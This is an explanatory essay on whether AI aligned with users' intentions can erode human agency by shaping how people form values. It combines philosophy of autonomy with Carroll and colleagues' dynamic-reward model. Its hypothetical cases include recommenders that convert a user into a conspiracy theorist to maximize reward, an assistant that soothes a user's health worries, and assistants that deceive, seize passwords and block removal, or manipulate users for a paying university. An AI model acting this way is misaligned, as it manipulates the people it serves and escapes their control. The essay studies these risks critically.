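# Whether aligned AI can weaken human agency by shaping how people form values and goals

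## The claim and its premises

AI alignment is the effort to build AI systems that pursue what people want or value. Most work in the field concerns systems that fail to do this because they misread an instruction, optimize a badly chosen measure, or work against the people who run them. A smaller body of work concerns systems that succeed. People come to want things by trying them, thinking about them and arguing with friends and family. An assistant that serves their wants well may take over part of that activity. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argued that systems aligned with human intentions will wear down people's control over their own future. The general claim is that an AI system can weaken human agency by changing how people form values and goals, even if it deceives nobody, seizes no power and meets the target its developers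 set.

### A student and her assistant

A seventeen-year-old student does not know what she wants to do. Over the years, she asks an AI assistant which subjects to keep, which degree to apply for, and which of two job offers to accept. The assistant uses her history to predict accurately how satisfied she will be with each option. It does what she asks, never tells her anything false, and does not act for any university or employer. She is pleased with every recommendation, both when she receives it and a year later. At first she tests the advice. She talks it over with an aunt, spends a miserable summer in a laboratory, and changes her mind about chemistry. By thirty she has stopped testing it. When a colleague asks what she would like to do next, she asks the assistant and is happy with its answer.

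The example assumes the assistant has everything that engineers usually struggle to achieve. If something has still gone wrong, it is that she no longer works out for herself what she wants.

Students already take such questions to chatbots. The education company EAB surveyed more than 5,000 American students in late 2025 and found that 46 percent used AI tools in their college search, up from 26 percent that spring (*Nearly Half of High School Students Now Use AI in College Search*, 2026). Prothero's *Teens Are Using AI to Research Colleges. Is That a Good Thing?* (2026) reported from the same survey that a quarter of students had ruled out a major because of what they learned through AI, and that 17 percent were considering a new one. These self-reports do not show that students have stopped choosing for themselves, since a persuasive teacher might produce similar answers.

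EdSurge's *Can AI Help Students Navigate the Career Chaos It’s Creating?* (2026) describes a conversation that went less smoothly. Lily Hatch, a high school junior in North Carolina, asked a chatbot which colleges would suit a future dermatologist. The chatbot recommended Wilmington because it is near a beach, then moved on to what she might look for in her life. Hatch noticed the change of subject and disliked it. The student in the example gets advice that fits her, so she has no such cue.

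### What a system can be aligned with

Whether the assistant counts as aligned depends on what its developers meant it to serve. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Christiano (2018) defined a system as aligned with a person when it is trying to do what she wants it to do. Researchers now call this intent alignment. The definition covers only motive, so an assistant that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is still aligned if it bought them because it thought she wanted apples. Christiano left open what "wanting" means, and thought it even more troublesome to define than "trying".

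*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) considers six possible targets for alignment: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and moral values. The argument about agency relies mainly on four of them.

A system aligned with instructions does what its user tells it. If it takes the instructions literally, the user can end up like King Midas, who got what he asked for but not what he wanted. Gabriel also describes a program trained to maximise its score in a racing game, which drove in circles and never finished the race. If the student asks for five degrees ranked by starting salary, she gets that ranking, whether or not salary is what she cares about.

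Alignment with intentions closes that gap. The assistant would work out that she asked about salary because she fears debt, and would bring up bursaries. But intentions can rest on mistakes, and an assistant aligned with them would act on those mistakes too.

Expressed preferences are those a person states or reveals through her choices. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) observes that existing efforts to align AI rely heavily on them, for example by giving users what their clicks suggest they want. Gabriel objects that people prefer things that harm them and that many different motives can explain the same behaviour. He also points to adaptive preferences, which form when limited options lead a person to stop wanting what is out of reach. A student from a town where nobody studies music may never want to study it, and an assistant that learns from her choices will find no evidence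 of such a wish.

Considered interests are what a person would want if she were informed and reasoned well, or what is in fact good for her. Gabriel treats these as two separate alignment targets, because someone can be fully informed and still want something bad for her. He also lists autonomy among the goods included in the most widespread accounts of well-being. An assistant aligned with considered interests would therefore have to treat the student's loss of her own judgement as a harm. Some critics respond to the whole claim on this basis, arguing that a truly aligned system would protect agency.

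Developers combine these targets. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, asks the model to weigh a user's immediate desires, final goals, unstated standards, autonomy and wellbeing. It accepts reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". This test works well for someone who wants a piece of code and doesn't want to learn programming. It is harder to apply to the student at thirty, because she has given up reflection.

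### Agency, autonomy, deliberation and preference formation

Agency is the capacity to form goals, deliberate about them and act on them effectively. Deliberation means weighing reasons about what to believe, value or do. Preference formation is broader and slower than deliberation. It includes all the experience, reflection, practice and exchange with others through which a person comes to want or value something. The summer in the laboratory is one example. Autonomy means governing one's life by values that count as one's own.

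*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) sets out the usual view of how values, preferences and goals differ: values are what people really care about, preferences depend on how they currently understand their options, and goals are strategies for pursuing a value. The student may value being useful to sick people, prefer nursing to pharmacy, and have the goal of passing an entrance exam.

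The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides autonomy into authenticity, which is having motives that are genuinely one's own, and agency, which it uses more narrowly to mean the opportunity, ability and freedom to enact one's choices. The student has lost little agency in this narrower sense, since she enrols, graduates and finds work. But the earlier process of forming her goals has weakened.

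A person can also be autonomous without deliberating much. A farmer who took up his parents' trade and outlook without much thought may still live by values that are his own. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, allows for cases like his. It does not treat deference, or the loss of a skill such as navigating by the stars once one has GPS, as disempowering in itself. On its account, a lost skill matters when the person needed it to see the world accurately, to judge by their own values or to act on those values. So evidence that people rely on AI or get worse at something is not enough to show that AI weakens their agency.

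### The five premises

The argument has five premises:

1. People's values come partly from processes that AI use changes.
2. A system can meet a target defined by the results of those processes without keeping the processes sound.
3. Useful AI systems tend to change the processes for the worse.
4. The change matters even to people who are satisfied with it.
5. At the scale of a whole society, the change could become irreversible.

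The first four premises, if true, describe a harm to individuals. Only the fifth makes that harm a danger to humanity, and a reader can reject it while accepting the other four.

Premise 1 fails if people's values settle early and experience merely uncovers them, so its defenders have to show that reflection, practice and argument help form those values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) supports part of this. It holds that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, which makes preferences a useful proxy for values but a poor target in themselves. This leaves open where the values come from. On that question, *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) draws on research suggesting that scarcity or security in a person's early years affects what she later prioritizes. The premise also requires AI to play a part in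 forming values. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) gives the example of students who develop their habits of thought with AI tutors, and adds that measures of what a person and an AI produce together miss this slower effect on the person. Defenders need only show that AI use changes how much people reflect, what they try or whom they argue with. Schools and television have long had such effects, so the premise gives little cause for alarm on its own.

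Premise 2 is a point of logic, and one clear case would establish it. An assistant can satisfy the student's preferences perfectly even if she formed them badly, just as officials can count votes accurately in a country without a free press. *Positive Alignment* (2026) makes the general claim that a system can obey every explicit rule and still degrade autonomy at scale. An economist might answer that autonomy is one more thing people prefer, so a system that serves their preferences will serve it too. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) accepts this answer where preferences are stable, informed and free of manipulation, but replies that autonomy is also a condition under which people form preferences. If the assistant weakens that condition, the student may come to value thinking for herself less than she did at seventeen, and the assistant will then serve that weaker preference. The premise is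 strong if the assistant is aligned to her instructions or expressed preferences. It is weaker if the assistant is aligned to her considered interests, since forming her preferences through a sound process may be part of what is good for her.

Premise 3 needs the most evidence because it asserts a general tendency. To support it, researchers would have to follow people for years, compare heavy users with otherwise similar people who use AI less, and measure something closer to value formation than test scores. A single survey cannot do this because, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, people who differ in AI use may have already differed in skill or motivation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites clinicians who became worse at detecting tumours unaided within months of getting AI support, but that is a change in a professional skill rather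 than in values. It also notes that researchers have no agreed definition of autonomy in interactions with AI, and little long-term data.

Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for disempowerment in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, which is some evidence against a general tendency. But they rated each conversation separately, and the student's decline might not show in any single one of hers. Whether the assistant weakened her agency also depends on what she would have done without it. She might have chosen a vocation through her own reasoning, or she might have followed her father into insurance.

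Premise 4 is a judgement about value, so no experiment will settle it. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) describes a user who has gradually handed over her judgement and is "entirely satisfied with the arrangement", and concludes that surface consent is no evidence of autonomy. That seems right, but it does not show that she has lost anything worth having. A defender of the premise could argue that forming one's own ends is good in itself, or could appeal to the user's own interests, since she may no longer notice if the advice stops suiting her and would be at a loss if the assistant disappeared. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) leans towards the second argument when it ranks a commitment that a person has examined and can revise above the satisfaction of an induced preference.

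Approval ratings are unlikely to reveal the loss. In feedback that Claude users submitted, Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. They say this could reflect a robust human desire to defer. If it does, anyone who wants to override that desire needs to give the student a reason. Otherwise, the remedy is paternalism, which means interfering with her choice for her own good.

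Premise 5 says "could", which makes it easier to defend but less informative. Its defenders need to show that individual losses add up across a society instead of cancelling out, and that the society also loses its ability to recover. One student can try to recover by putting her assistant away for a year. A society recovers through people who see what has been lost, want it back and can teach it to others. The premise requires that there be too few of these people left for the society to recover.

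*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) starts from the premise that humanity's goals emerge as billions of people argue, imitate one another and revise their views. It argues that AI systems can shift those goals by filtering the ideas people encounter. Tomašev and colleagues model value lock-in, in which personal assistants pull users back towards values learned earlier while circumstances change. Neither account reports observations of a real society, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls such society-wide effects "highly speculative". *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 272 experts, lists loss of human agency and autonomy as a risk category, but its inclusion gives little indication of whether the loss would be permanent.

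### Deception, power-seeking and manipulation

Better-known dangers can also cost a person control of her life, and small changes to the example produce them.

Suppose the assistant tells the student that nine in ten law graduates find work within a year, when its data show that five in ten do. This is deception, because the assistant gives her a belief it has grounds to reject. Telling her the right number would undo much of the harm, but in the original example she has had the right numbers all along.

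If the assistant obtained her passwords, filed applications she never asked for and blocked her attempts to remove it, it would be seeking power and taking control away from her. In the original case, she could delete the assistant at any time but doesn't want to. Mitelut and colleagues make the same distinction, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* also holds that humanity's goals can drift without any AI seizing control.

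An assistant would be manipulating a student on a third party's behalf if a university paid its developer for each enrolment and the assistant played on her fear of failure to steer her there. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* describes a similar commercial case, in which a platform learns which emotional states raise engagement and makes leaving psychologically difficult. The platform's owner profits from this influence, and a regulator could forbid it. As another example of AI affecting how preferences form, the paper describes a delegate that acts on a person's stated objective while narrowing her capacity to revise it. An assistant that serves only the student is closer to this delegate than to the platform, since there is no hidden beneficiary to expose.

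Real products blur this last boundary. *Situating Vulnerability* separates stealth influence, where a system presses a user towards a decision without her noticing, from substitution, where it gradually takes over functions she used to perform herself. But it traces substitution partly to addictive design, so a company's interests are involved there too. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) lists as an open research question how to tell genuine moral assistance from subtle manipulation.

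The distinctions affect which evidence is relevant. In some of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues flagged, Claude confirmed a user's elaborate story of persecution. A more truthful assistant would have avoided that, but the student's assistant is already truthful. Other conversations are closer to her case because users asked Claude to judge a partner's character, or to give them the exact words of a personal message, which they then sent.

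## When a preference is a person's own

Every preference has outside causes, such as parents, teachers, friends, advertisers and luck. Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) begins by granting that no person is self-made. So anyone who worries that an influence leaves people with values that are not their own has to say which causes do this and why the others don't. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, argue that AI decision support can bias how people form values and so change those values inauthentically, but philosophers have disagreed for fifty years about what makes a value authentic.

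Four invented people can help test their answers. Tom was bored at fourteen until a Latin teacher made an effort to help him, and he now wants to be a classicist. Ruth grew up in a strict religious household and has kept its faith. Daniel spent a year seeing advertisements that linked a certain watch with being admired, and he now wants the watch. Nina joined a group whose members cut her off from her friends, kept her short of sleep and praised her whenever she agreed with them, and she now wants to give the group her savings. Most people would say that Tom's wish is his own and Nina's is not, but they would probably hesitate over Ruth and Daniel.

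Nobody stops any of the four from doing what they want, so the problem in Nina's case is whether her wish is authentic. Hypnosis and subliminal messages raise the same problem because, as *Autonomy and Personal History* points out, they make a person want to do something rather than prevent her from acting.

### Endorsement on reflection

In Harry Frankfurt's 1971 article *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, whether a desire that moves a person is his own depends on whether he wants to be moved by it. People have first-order desires, which are desires to do things, and also desires about their desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and want not to want it. Frankfurt gave most weight to second-order volitions, which Sider, in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, defines as wanting something to be your will, where your will is the desire that actually produces action.

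Frankfurt illustrated this with drug addicts. The unwilling addict hates his craving and wants his desire to abstain to win, so when he takes the drug he acts on a desire he has disowned. The willing addict is glad of his craving. According to Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory*, he would do whatever was necessary to get it back if it faded. Frankfurt held that this addict has made the desire his own even though he could not have resisted it. A third addict, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, has no view about which of his desires should win.

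This works well for Daniel. His desire for the watch is his own, wherever it came from, if he is content to be a man who likes expensive watches, but it is just something that has happened to him if he is uncomfortable with wanting it.

Gerald Dworkin's *The Concept of Autonomy* (1981) also required a person to identify with the influences that motivate him, but added that nothing may influence this identification so as to make it "in some way alien to the individual" (quoted in Vice 1999, *Personal Autonomy*). Dworkin called this requirement procedural independence. His *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988) later defined autonomy as a capacity. An autonomous person can reflect critically on her first-order preferences and can accept them or try to change them in the light of higher-order ones (cited in Colburn 2011, *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*). Under this definition, Daniel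 would not need to have thought about the watch, as long as he was able to.

In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman considers the capacity to reflect too weak a condition for autonomy. Someone may have this capacity but never use it, and go on acting on traits they would find unacceptable if they reflected on them. An unwilling addict may reflect constantly and understand his life very well, but still be unable to change it.

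Nina's case is a more serious problem. She has reflected on her wish to give away her savings and approves of it, but the group produced both the wish and the approval. One could ask whether she approves of her approval, but the group may have produced that too, and the same question arises at every further level. Philosophers call this the regress problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt tried to stop the regress by appealing first to a person's "decisive commitments" and later to her satisfaction with her motives, meaning that she feels no restlessness or resistance when they move her. Nina is decisive and feels no restlessness because her recruiters worked hard to make her that way.

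A person's reflective view of their desires can even be less authentic than the desires themselves. Colburn retells an example from Marilyn Friedman, in which a woman's upbringing has taught her to want to obey her husband. She does not want to wash the dishes, but she wishes she did not have such disobedient desires. Frankfurt's model gives priority to this second-order desire. Friedman thought the woman might be more autonomous if she left the dishes unwashed and revised her views on obedience.

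Frankfurt accepted this consequence for people like Nina, at least for responsibility. He wrote, in a passage that the philosopher Alfred Mele (2025) quotes in *Moral Responsibility*, that if someone is wholeheartedly behind a desire, "it really does not matter how he got that way". *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation, and Blame* also defends the view that how a person acquired her values is largely irrelevant to her moral responsibility. That may be right about blame. If Nina steals from her sister for the group, her sister has reason to be angry with her. But that doesn't make the wish to steal Nina's own, because a person can be responsible for acting on a desire that isn't her own.

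Dworkin has a better reply, since he can say that Nina's identification lacks procedural independence. But he then has to explain which influences make an identification alien, and that was the original question.

### Learning where a desire came from

In 1991, Christman proposed that whether a desire is a person's own depends on how it developed. Mele's *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993) sets out Christman's conditions. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development while attending to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it. Her lack of resistance must not be due to factors that inhibit self-reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

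Ruth is a counterexample to this version. At sixteen she would have fought her parents' rules about books and dancing if she had understood what they were for. At forty she still thinks the rules were too strict, but she is glad of the faith they left her with, and it would be odd to tell her that the faith is not her own.

Christman avoids this result in his later version by considering whether a person would disavow the trait itself if she knew how she had come to have it. Someone may think her upbringing was too restrictive and still accept how she turned out, so her opinion of the process is not decisive. He contrasts this with a devoted revolutionary who discovers that she is devoted only because people once kidnapped and tortured her, a memory she had suppressed. If she would disavow her cause on learning this, her autonomy is in question.

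To disavow a trait, in Christman's sense, is to feel constricted by it, as though by an outside force, and to want to reject or change it. Mixed feelings are not enough, so Ruth can have doubts on some Sundays and remain autonomous. The test also allows two people to respond differently to the same advertisement. If Daniel read the agency's research on lonely men in their thirties, he might laugh and buy the watch anyway, while another man might feel sick and never want it again.

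For Nina, though, the test's result depends on her present state of mind. Suppose a journalist shows her the group's recruiting manual, with its instructions about sleep and praise. She reads it and says that the methods were harsh but she needed them. Weimer (2009) argues more generally in *Beyond History* that a person's present mental structure determines how she would respond to learning her history, so a manipulator who controls that structure can control the response.

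Christman can partly answer this objection because he excludes reflection that takes place under distorting factors, such as drugs, intimidation that stops a person from considering alternatives, and an education that severely limits her chances to ask questions. Nina's approval therefore doesn't count while she is exhausted and afraid. But if she reads the manual ten years later, rested and unafraid, only the convictions that the group gave her could still distort her judgement. Christman cannot dismiss those as distorting unless he already has a way to tell that they are not hers.

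The test can also fail in the other direction, because people sometimes disavow what is most truly theirs. Christman discusses the example of Jude in Thomas Hardy's *Jude the Obscure*. Jude is in love with his cousin Sue, but his Christian upbringing leads him to tell himself that he feels only a relative's concern. Reflection alienates him from the love that drives him. Christman accepts versions of this criticism but still defends reflection, partly because liberal politics needs to treat people as the fundamental representatives of their own values, even if they don't know themselves well. That is a good reason for the state not to overrule Jude, but it doesn't show that he is right about himself.

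### Identical values, different histories

Mele relies less on what the person would say. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), he describes two equally talented philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works tirelessly and loves it, while Beth cares more about other things. Their dean wants Beth to be more productive, so he has brainwashers give her values just like Ann's without her knowledge. Beth wakes up eager to work, thinks about her new enthusiasm and approves of it completely.

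Ann and Beth are now alike in every respect that matters to Frankfurt. If Ann's values are her own and Beth's are not, ownership must depend on something besides a person's present state of mind, and the obvious candidate is her history. A defender of Frankfurt can reply that both women own their values. Mele makes that reply harder to accept with another example, in which an exceptionally kind woman who worked hard to become kind wakes up with the values of a ruthless killer. It would be strange to say that the new values are hers as the old ones were. Still, the argument rests on an intuition about a case that has never happened.

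Beth need not have lost her power to criticise herself, contrary to a reply Weimer also considers. The brainwashers can leave it intact but make the new values so central that she uses them to judge everything else. When she reflects, she seldom questions her love of work and instead asks whether her hobbies and friendships fit it.

According to Mele, Beth acquired the values in a way that bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life, such as her ability to assess and revise her principles, and as a result she is practically unable to get rid of them. Tom's teacher changed him as much as the dean changed Beth, but by giving him texts to read and arguing with him about what they meant, and Tom could have judged the arguments bad.

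A preference that a person formed autonomously may not remain her own. Mele imagines an addiction specialist, Alice, who decides after careful thought to become addicted to heroin to study the experience firsthand. She later judges the experiment too dangerous but can't stop wanting the drug. Although she developed the desire autonomously, she no longer possesses it autonomously. In the 1993 paper, Mele proposed that a person autonomously possesses a desire only if she can shed it or does not rationally judge it best to shed it. Weimer argues that any historical account needs some requirement of this kind, since people need continuing control over their values as well as control over how they acquired them.

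A person also doesn't need a long record of choosing her values. Mele imagines a woman called Athena who magically comes into existence as an adult, with a full set of beliefs and values that she can shed. He sees no obvious reason to deny that the values are hers. If he is right, historical accounts should require only that certain things have not happened to a person. This matters because most people never chose the values they started with.

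Real manipulation is less clear-cut than Beth's. Nina's recruiters took eighteen months and gave her arguments, some of which were good. They bypassed her judgement at some points and engaged it at others, so whether her wish is her own may be a matter of degree. Children raise a different difficulty, because no one can bypass a capacity for judgement before it exists, and Ruth's parents began teaching her before she had much capacity to assess anything.

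### The fox and the grapes

The dean and the recruiters intended to change someone's values, but a shortage of options can change them without anyone intending it. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of a fox who sees grapes he cannot reach, decides they are sour, and stops wanting them. Elster used the story against the utilitarian view that it is right to satisfy people's desires. If desires adapt without limit to what is available, whatever anyone does will satisfy them, and the view gives no guidance. Satisfying an adapted desire also doesn't seem good enough, because the fox would have been better off with the grapes.

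Elster did not condemn every adjustment to circumstances. He contrasted the fox with people who engage in character planning, which means deliberately shaping one's wants to fit what is possible. A concert pianist who injures her hand might decide to look for things to love in teaching and, after two hard years, come to prefer it. Or she might notice one day that she thinks concerts are vulgar, without realizing that her injury influenced that opinion. Both changes are responses to the same loss, but only the second resembles the fox's.

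The difference is hard to define. Elster described the fox's kind of change as one that happens behind the person's back. Colburn replies that many harmless preferences form unconsciously, including the wish for dinner. He also objects that Elster never defines autonomy and treats it as whatever remains after removing the desires that bad mechanisms produce, which leaves no way to explain why those mechanisms are bad. Colburn proposes that adaptive preferences involve covert influence, meaning that the person is necessarily unaware of what explains them. If the pianist thinks concerts are vulgar because she can no longer give them, she can't sincerely accept that as her reason. Once she recognized it, she would have to find another reason or give up the opinion. But she can say openly that she took up teaching because of her hand, and still love teaching.

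This test is useful for advertising. A campaign that works only if the buyer doesn't notice how it influences him is covert in Colburn's sense. But plenty of advertising works even on people who know how it influences them. Daniel may understand why the watch makes him think of being admired and still want it. If something is wrong with his desire, the problem isn't that its explanation is hidden from him.

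### Depending on other people

Relational accounts of autonomy hold that people become able to govern themselves through their relations with others, so the safest preferences are not simply those that other people had no part in. These accounts also hold that bad relations can take that ability away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) describes one way this happens. To form her own point of view, a person needs enough self-respect and self-trust to take her own reasoning seriously, and others can prevent her from developing them.

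This account identifies something in Nina's case that the others leave out. Whenever she had a doubt, the group told her it was a symptom of how damaged she was. She can still reason, but she has learned to discount her own conclusions. Tom's teacher, by contrast, treated his clumsy translations as attempts to say something and asked him to defend them. Tom depends on his teacher for his love of Latin and, to some extent, for his confidence to disagree with him.

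The requirement should not be too strict. A man with a very low opinion of himself can clearly still love his garden. He needs only enough trust in his judgement to notice if he stops loving it and to take that change seriously.

Some relational philosophers go further and require substantive independence. On their view, a person who lives under another's command is not autonomous, however freely she entered the arrangement. This excludes the obedient wife, but it would also seem to exclude nuns and perhaps soldiers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) notes the danger that "autonomous" would then apply only to ways of life the theorist approves of. Christman disagrees with the stricter view. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Politics of Persons*, he allows in his 2009 book that a person can be autonomous while holding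 deep and unquestioned commitments, some so central to who she is that it would be unrealistic to require that she be able to reject them. Ruth's faith may be like that. The weaker relational requirement fits her better because it depends on whether she can think for herself within her way of life, not on whether that way of life is good.

### Values that an earlier self could not approve

At fourteen, Tom would have been appalled to learn that he would spend his evenings on Ovid. If autonomy required people to approve changes to their values in advance, falling in love and much of education would violate it.

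L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) explains why prior approval is often impossible. Some experiences teach a person something she could not have learned otherwise, and also change what she cares about. Paul's main real example is having a child, and she also imagines becoming a vampire. All the vampires say they love it, but they are judging by the preferences they have as vampires. A human cannot work out how good that life would be for her, and it is unclear whether her present or later preferences should decide. Paul suggests that she can still choose rationally if she considers whether she wants to discover what the new life and its new preferences would be like.

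The vampire example also shows that later approval proves little about whether a preference is a person's own. Nina is delighted that she joined the group, so if approval afterwards were enough, we would have to excuse her recruiters. Requiring approval beforehand doesn't work either, because we would then have to condemn Tom's teacher.

Agnes Callard, in *Aspiration* (2018), argues that people seldom acquire major values through a single choice and instead work their way into them. Her example is a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to come to love classical music, and who knows that she is failing to hear what is good about it. Callard calls the student's reasons proleptic, meaning that she acts on a partial grasp of a value in anticipation of a fuller one later. She may need help from lesser motives, such as a good grade or a promised treat, but she knows that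 they are not the real point. On this view, a person can be the author of a change that her earlier self could not evaluate, because she makes the effort herself and at each stage sees a little more of what she is aiming at.

This fits Tom, who worked at first to please his teacher and later because he could tell he was missing something in the poems. It also separates him from Beth, who made no effort. But Nina might claim to be an aspirant too. The group told her that she would understand its teaching when she was more advanced, and music teachers say much the same thing, so a beginner can find it hard to tell the two promises apart.

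The two cases differ in what happens to a learner who decides that the pursuit has no value. Tom could have dropped Latin at sixteen and lost, at most, his teacher's good opinion. He also had other teachers, and friends who thought Latin was ridiculous. Nina would have lost everyone she knew, and the group had taught her to see her disappointment as a personal failing. Callard's account describes how a person can make a new value her own, but it needs to add that she must also be able to conclude that it isn't worth holding.

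### The hard cases again

Changing the details of the four cases can change the verdicts. Suppose Tom's teacher is so charming that his pupils never disagree with him, and he has taught them to despise anyone who prefers chemistry. He then has something in common with Nina's recruiters, even if he means well. A teacher who says he teaches people to think for themselves may still be indoctrinating them. *What Can we Learn from 'Postmodern' Critiques of Education* takes seriously the worry that an education for autonomy may involve authoritarian indoctrination. The deciding factor is how Tom's teacher treats a pupil who gives reasons for finding Virgil boring.

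The fair test of an upbringing is whether it lets the child develop her own judgement, since Ruth's parents could not have consulted her judgement before she had any. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the intuition that a person whose education left her unable to question her own attitudes would be governed by her "programmers". Ruth's faith can be her own even if her parents forbade some books, provided they taught her to read closely and answered her questions. If they punished her questions, her lack of doubts at forty is poor evidence that her faith is her own.

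Daniel's desire for the watch matters less than any of this because it is shallow, he could lose it within a month, and he can still criticise it. Advertising is more worrying when it is constant and aims at something central, such as what a girl thinks her body should look like. It may then change the standards she would have used to judge the advertisements, as the brainwashers changed Beth's.

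Even Nina's case can change over time. Suppose she leaves the group, spends years among people who think it was monstrous, and decides she still believes in giving most of her money away. The group caused that belief, but she has now examined it in conditions the group did not control, and it would be insulting to tell her the belief isn't her own.

None of these verdicts requires a person to have invented a preference, chosen it consciously, approved of it beforehand or formed it alone. The conditions that survive are these:

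- She would not disavow the preference if she learned how she came to have it.
- She can reflect on it without fear or exhaustion, knows of real alternatives, and trusts her own judgement enough to act on what she concludes.
- The influences that produced it worked largely through her capacity to assess reasons and experience or, if she was a child, left her able to develop that capacity.
- Its hold on her does not depend on her failing to see what explains it.
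- If she came to judge that she should give it up, she could do so, and other people would not make the cost of trying prohibitive.

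## Serving preferences that the system can change

Whether a preference is a person's own depends largely on how she came to have it. The usual methods for training AI systems leave out that history and fit the system to one fixed description of what people want. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) asked what such a system does if people's preferences change and the system can influence them. Their work makes the argument's second premise precise. In their model, a system can meet its target by moving a person towards preferences that are easier to satisfy.

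One example is a woman called Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order her fast food. The assistant has to choose which instruction to follow. Suppose its developers trained it to maximize her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health raised her satisfaction more than urging her to eat well. The best policy for that objective is to soothe her. She ends up happy with her diet and her assistant, although she might have been horrified by this outcome when she gave the first instruction.

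### A model in which wants can move

Researchers usually describe this kind of problem as a Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical model of decisions made in steps. At each step, the world is in some state s and the system takes an action a. The world then moves to a new state s′, with probabilities that depend on s and a, and a reward function R assigns the step a number. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. The best policy has the highest expected total reward over a horizon of H steps.

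Carroll and colleagues add the person to this model and call the result a Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP. It has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the world.
- Θ, the person's possible cognitive states. A cognitive state θ includes anything about her that affects how she evaluates events, such as her preferences, beliefs and moods.
- A, the actions open to the system.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), a transition function that gives the probability of the next state of the world together with the person's next cognitive state.
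- R_θ(s, a, s′), a separate reward function for each θ.

The transition function covers θ as well as s, so the system's actions can change what the person wants. The model also represents how a person in one cognitive state evaluates what happens while in another. For example, a man's opinion at breakfast of the drinks he will want at midnight may differ from his opinion of them at midnight.

A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best under the reward function of every cognitive state the person could reach. That is, no policy π maximizes the expected value of Σₜ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) for all θ in Θ. If one policy is best for every θ, designers can choose it, but otherwise they have to decide which of the person's evaluations count.

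θ can change without a change in a person's values. Carroll and colleagues informally define R_θ as whatever a state-of-the-art reward-learning technique would produce if applied to the person in her current state. Such a technique picks up hunger and false beliefs along with values, so θ may change when someone has just eaten breakfast and no longer wants any. The people who collect feedback may also try to shape that feedback. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) studies ways to influence people so that their stated preferences fit the mathematical model that a training method assumes. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) objects that the DR-MDP framework does not engage with the idea that values have layers. The objection is fair, so a result about θ needs further argument before it applies to someone's deeper commitments.

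Carroll and colleagues doubt that a single "true" reward function lies beneath a person's shifting evaluations. Finding one might avoid the problem, but they also argue that nobody could do so in practice, since it would require either a complete theory of human bias or an unbiased person to ask.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Their main example is a man called Bob, whose recommender system can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, Bob is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he returns to his ordinary self. Bob evaluates the two actions very differently in his two cognitive states:

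| Bob's cognitive state | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

Ordinary Bob wants the system never to show him this material, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist. If he became one, he would want the system always to show it to him. No policy is best by both sets of preferences, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

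Suppose the system maximizes real-time reward, which means that Bob evaluates each step in the cognitive state he is in at that step. A recommender trained to maximize clicks over time does roughly this. With a horizon of one step, doing nothing earns 10 and showing Bob a conspiracy theory earns −100, so the system does nothing. With two steps, doing nothing earns 20 and influencing him at both steps earns −100 + 100 = 0, so the system still does nothing. With three steps, doing nothing earns 30, but influencing him at every step earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. The gap widens with longer horizons because Bob objects to the influence only at the first step and, once converted, approves of it at every later step. Over H steps, influence earns 100(H − 2) and doing nothing earns 10H, which for ten steps is 800 against 100.

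The system never misreads Bob and has no sponsor to benefit, yet it still does best by converting him. It therefore differs from the systems that *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns about, which engage in "preference laundering" by gradually shifting users' preferences in commercially or politically valuable directions. The arithmetic does not depend on deception, although the example can look deceptive because conspiracy theories are usually false. If the system showed Bob accurate articles about an absorbing hobby that he would now hate to take up, and he gave the same ratings, it would push him into the hobby.

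A defender of real-time reward can accept the result, because if the converted Bob really gets +100 from each step, perhaps he is better off. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes Bob's ratings before and after conversion are on the same scale, and that adding them up over time measures how well his life goes. Philosophers dispute both assumptions. The defender might also say that if ordinary Bob minded so much, he would have rated the first step far below −100. But then the convert could raise his ratings in response, and neither would have a reason to stop escalating.

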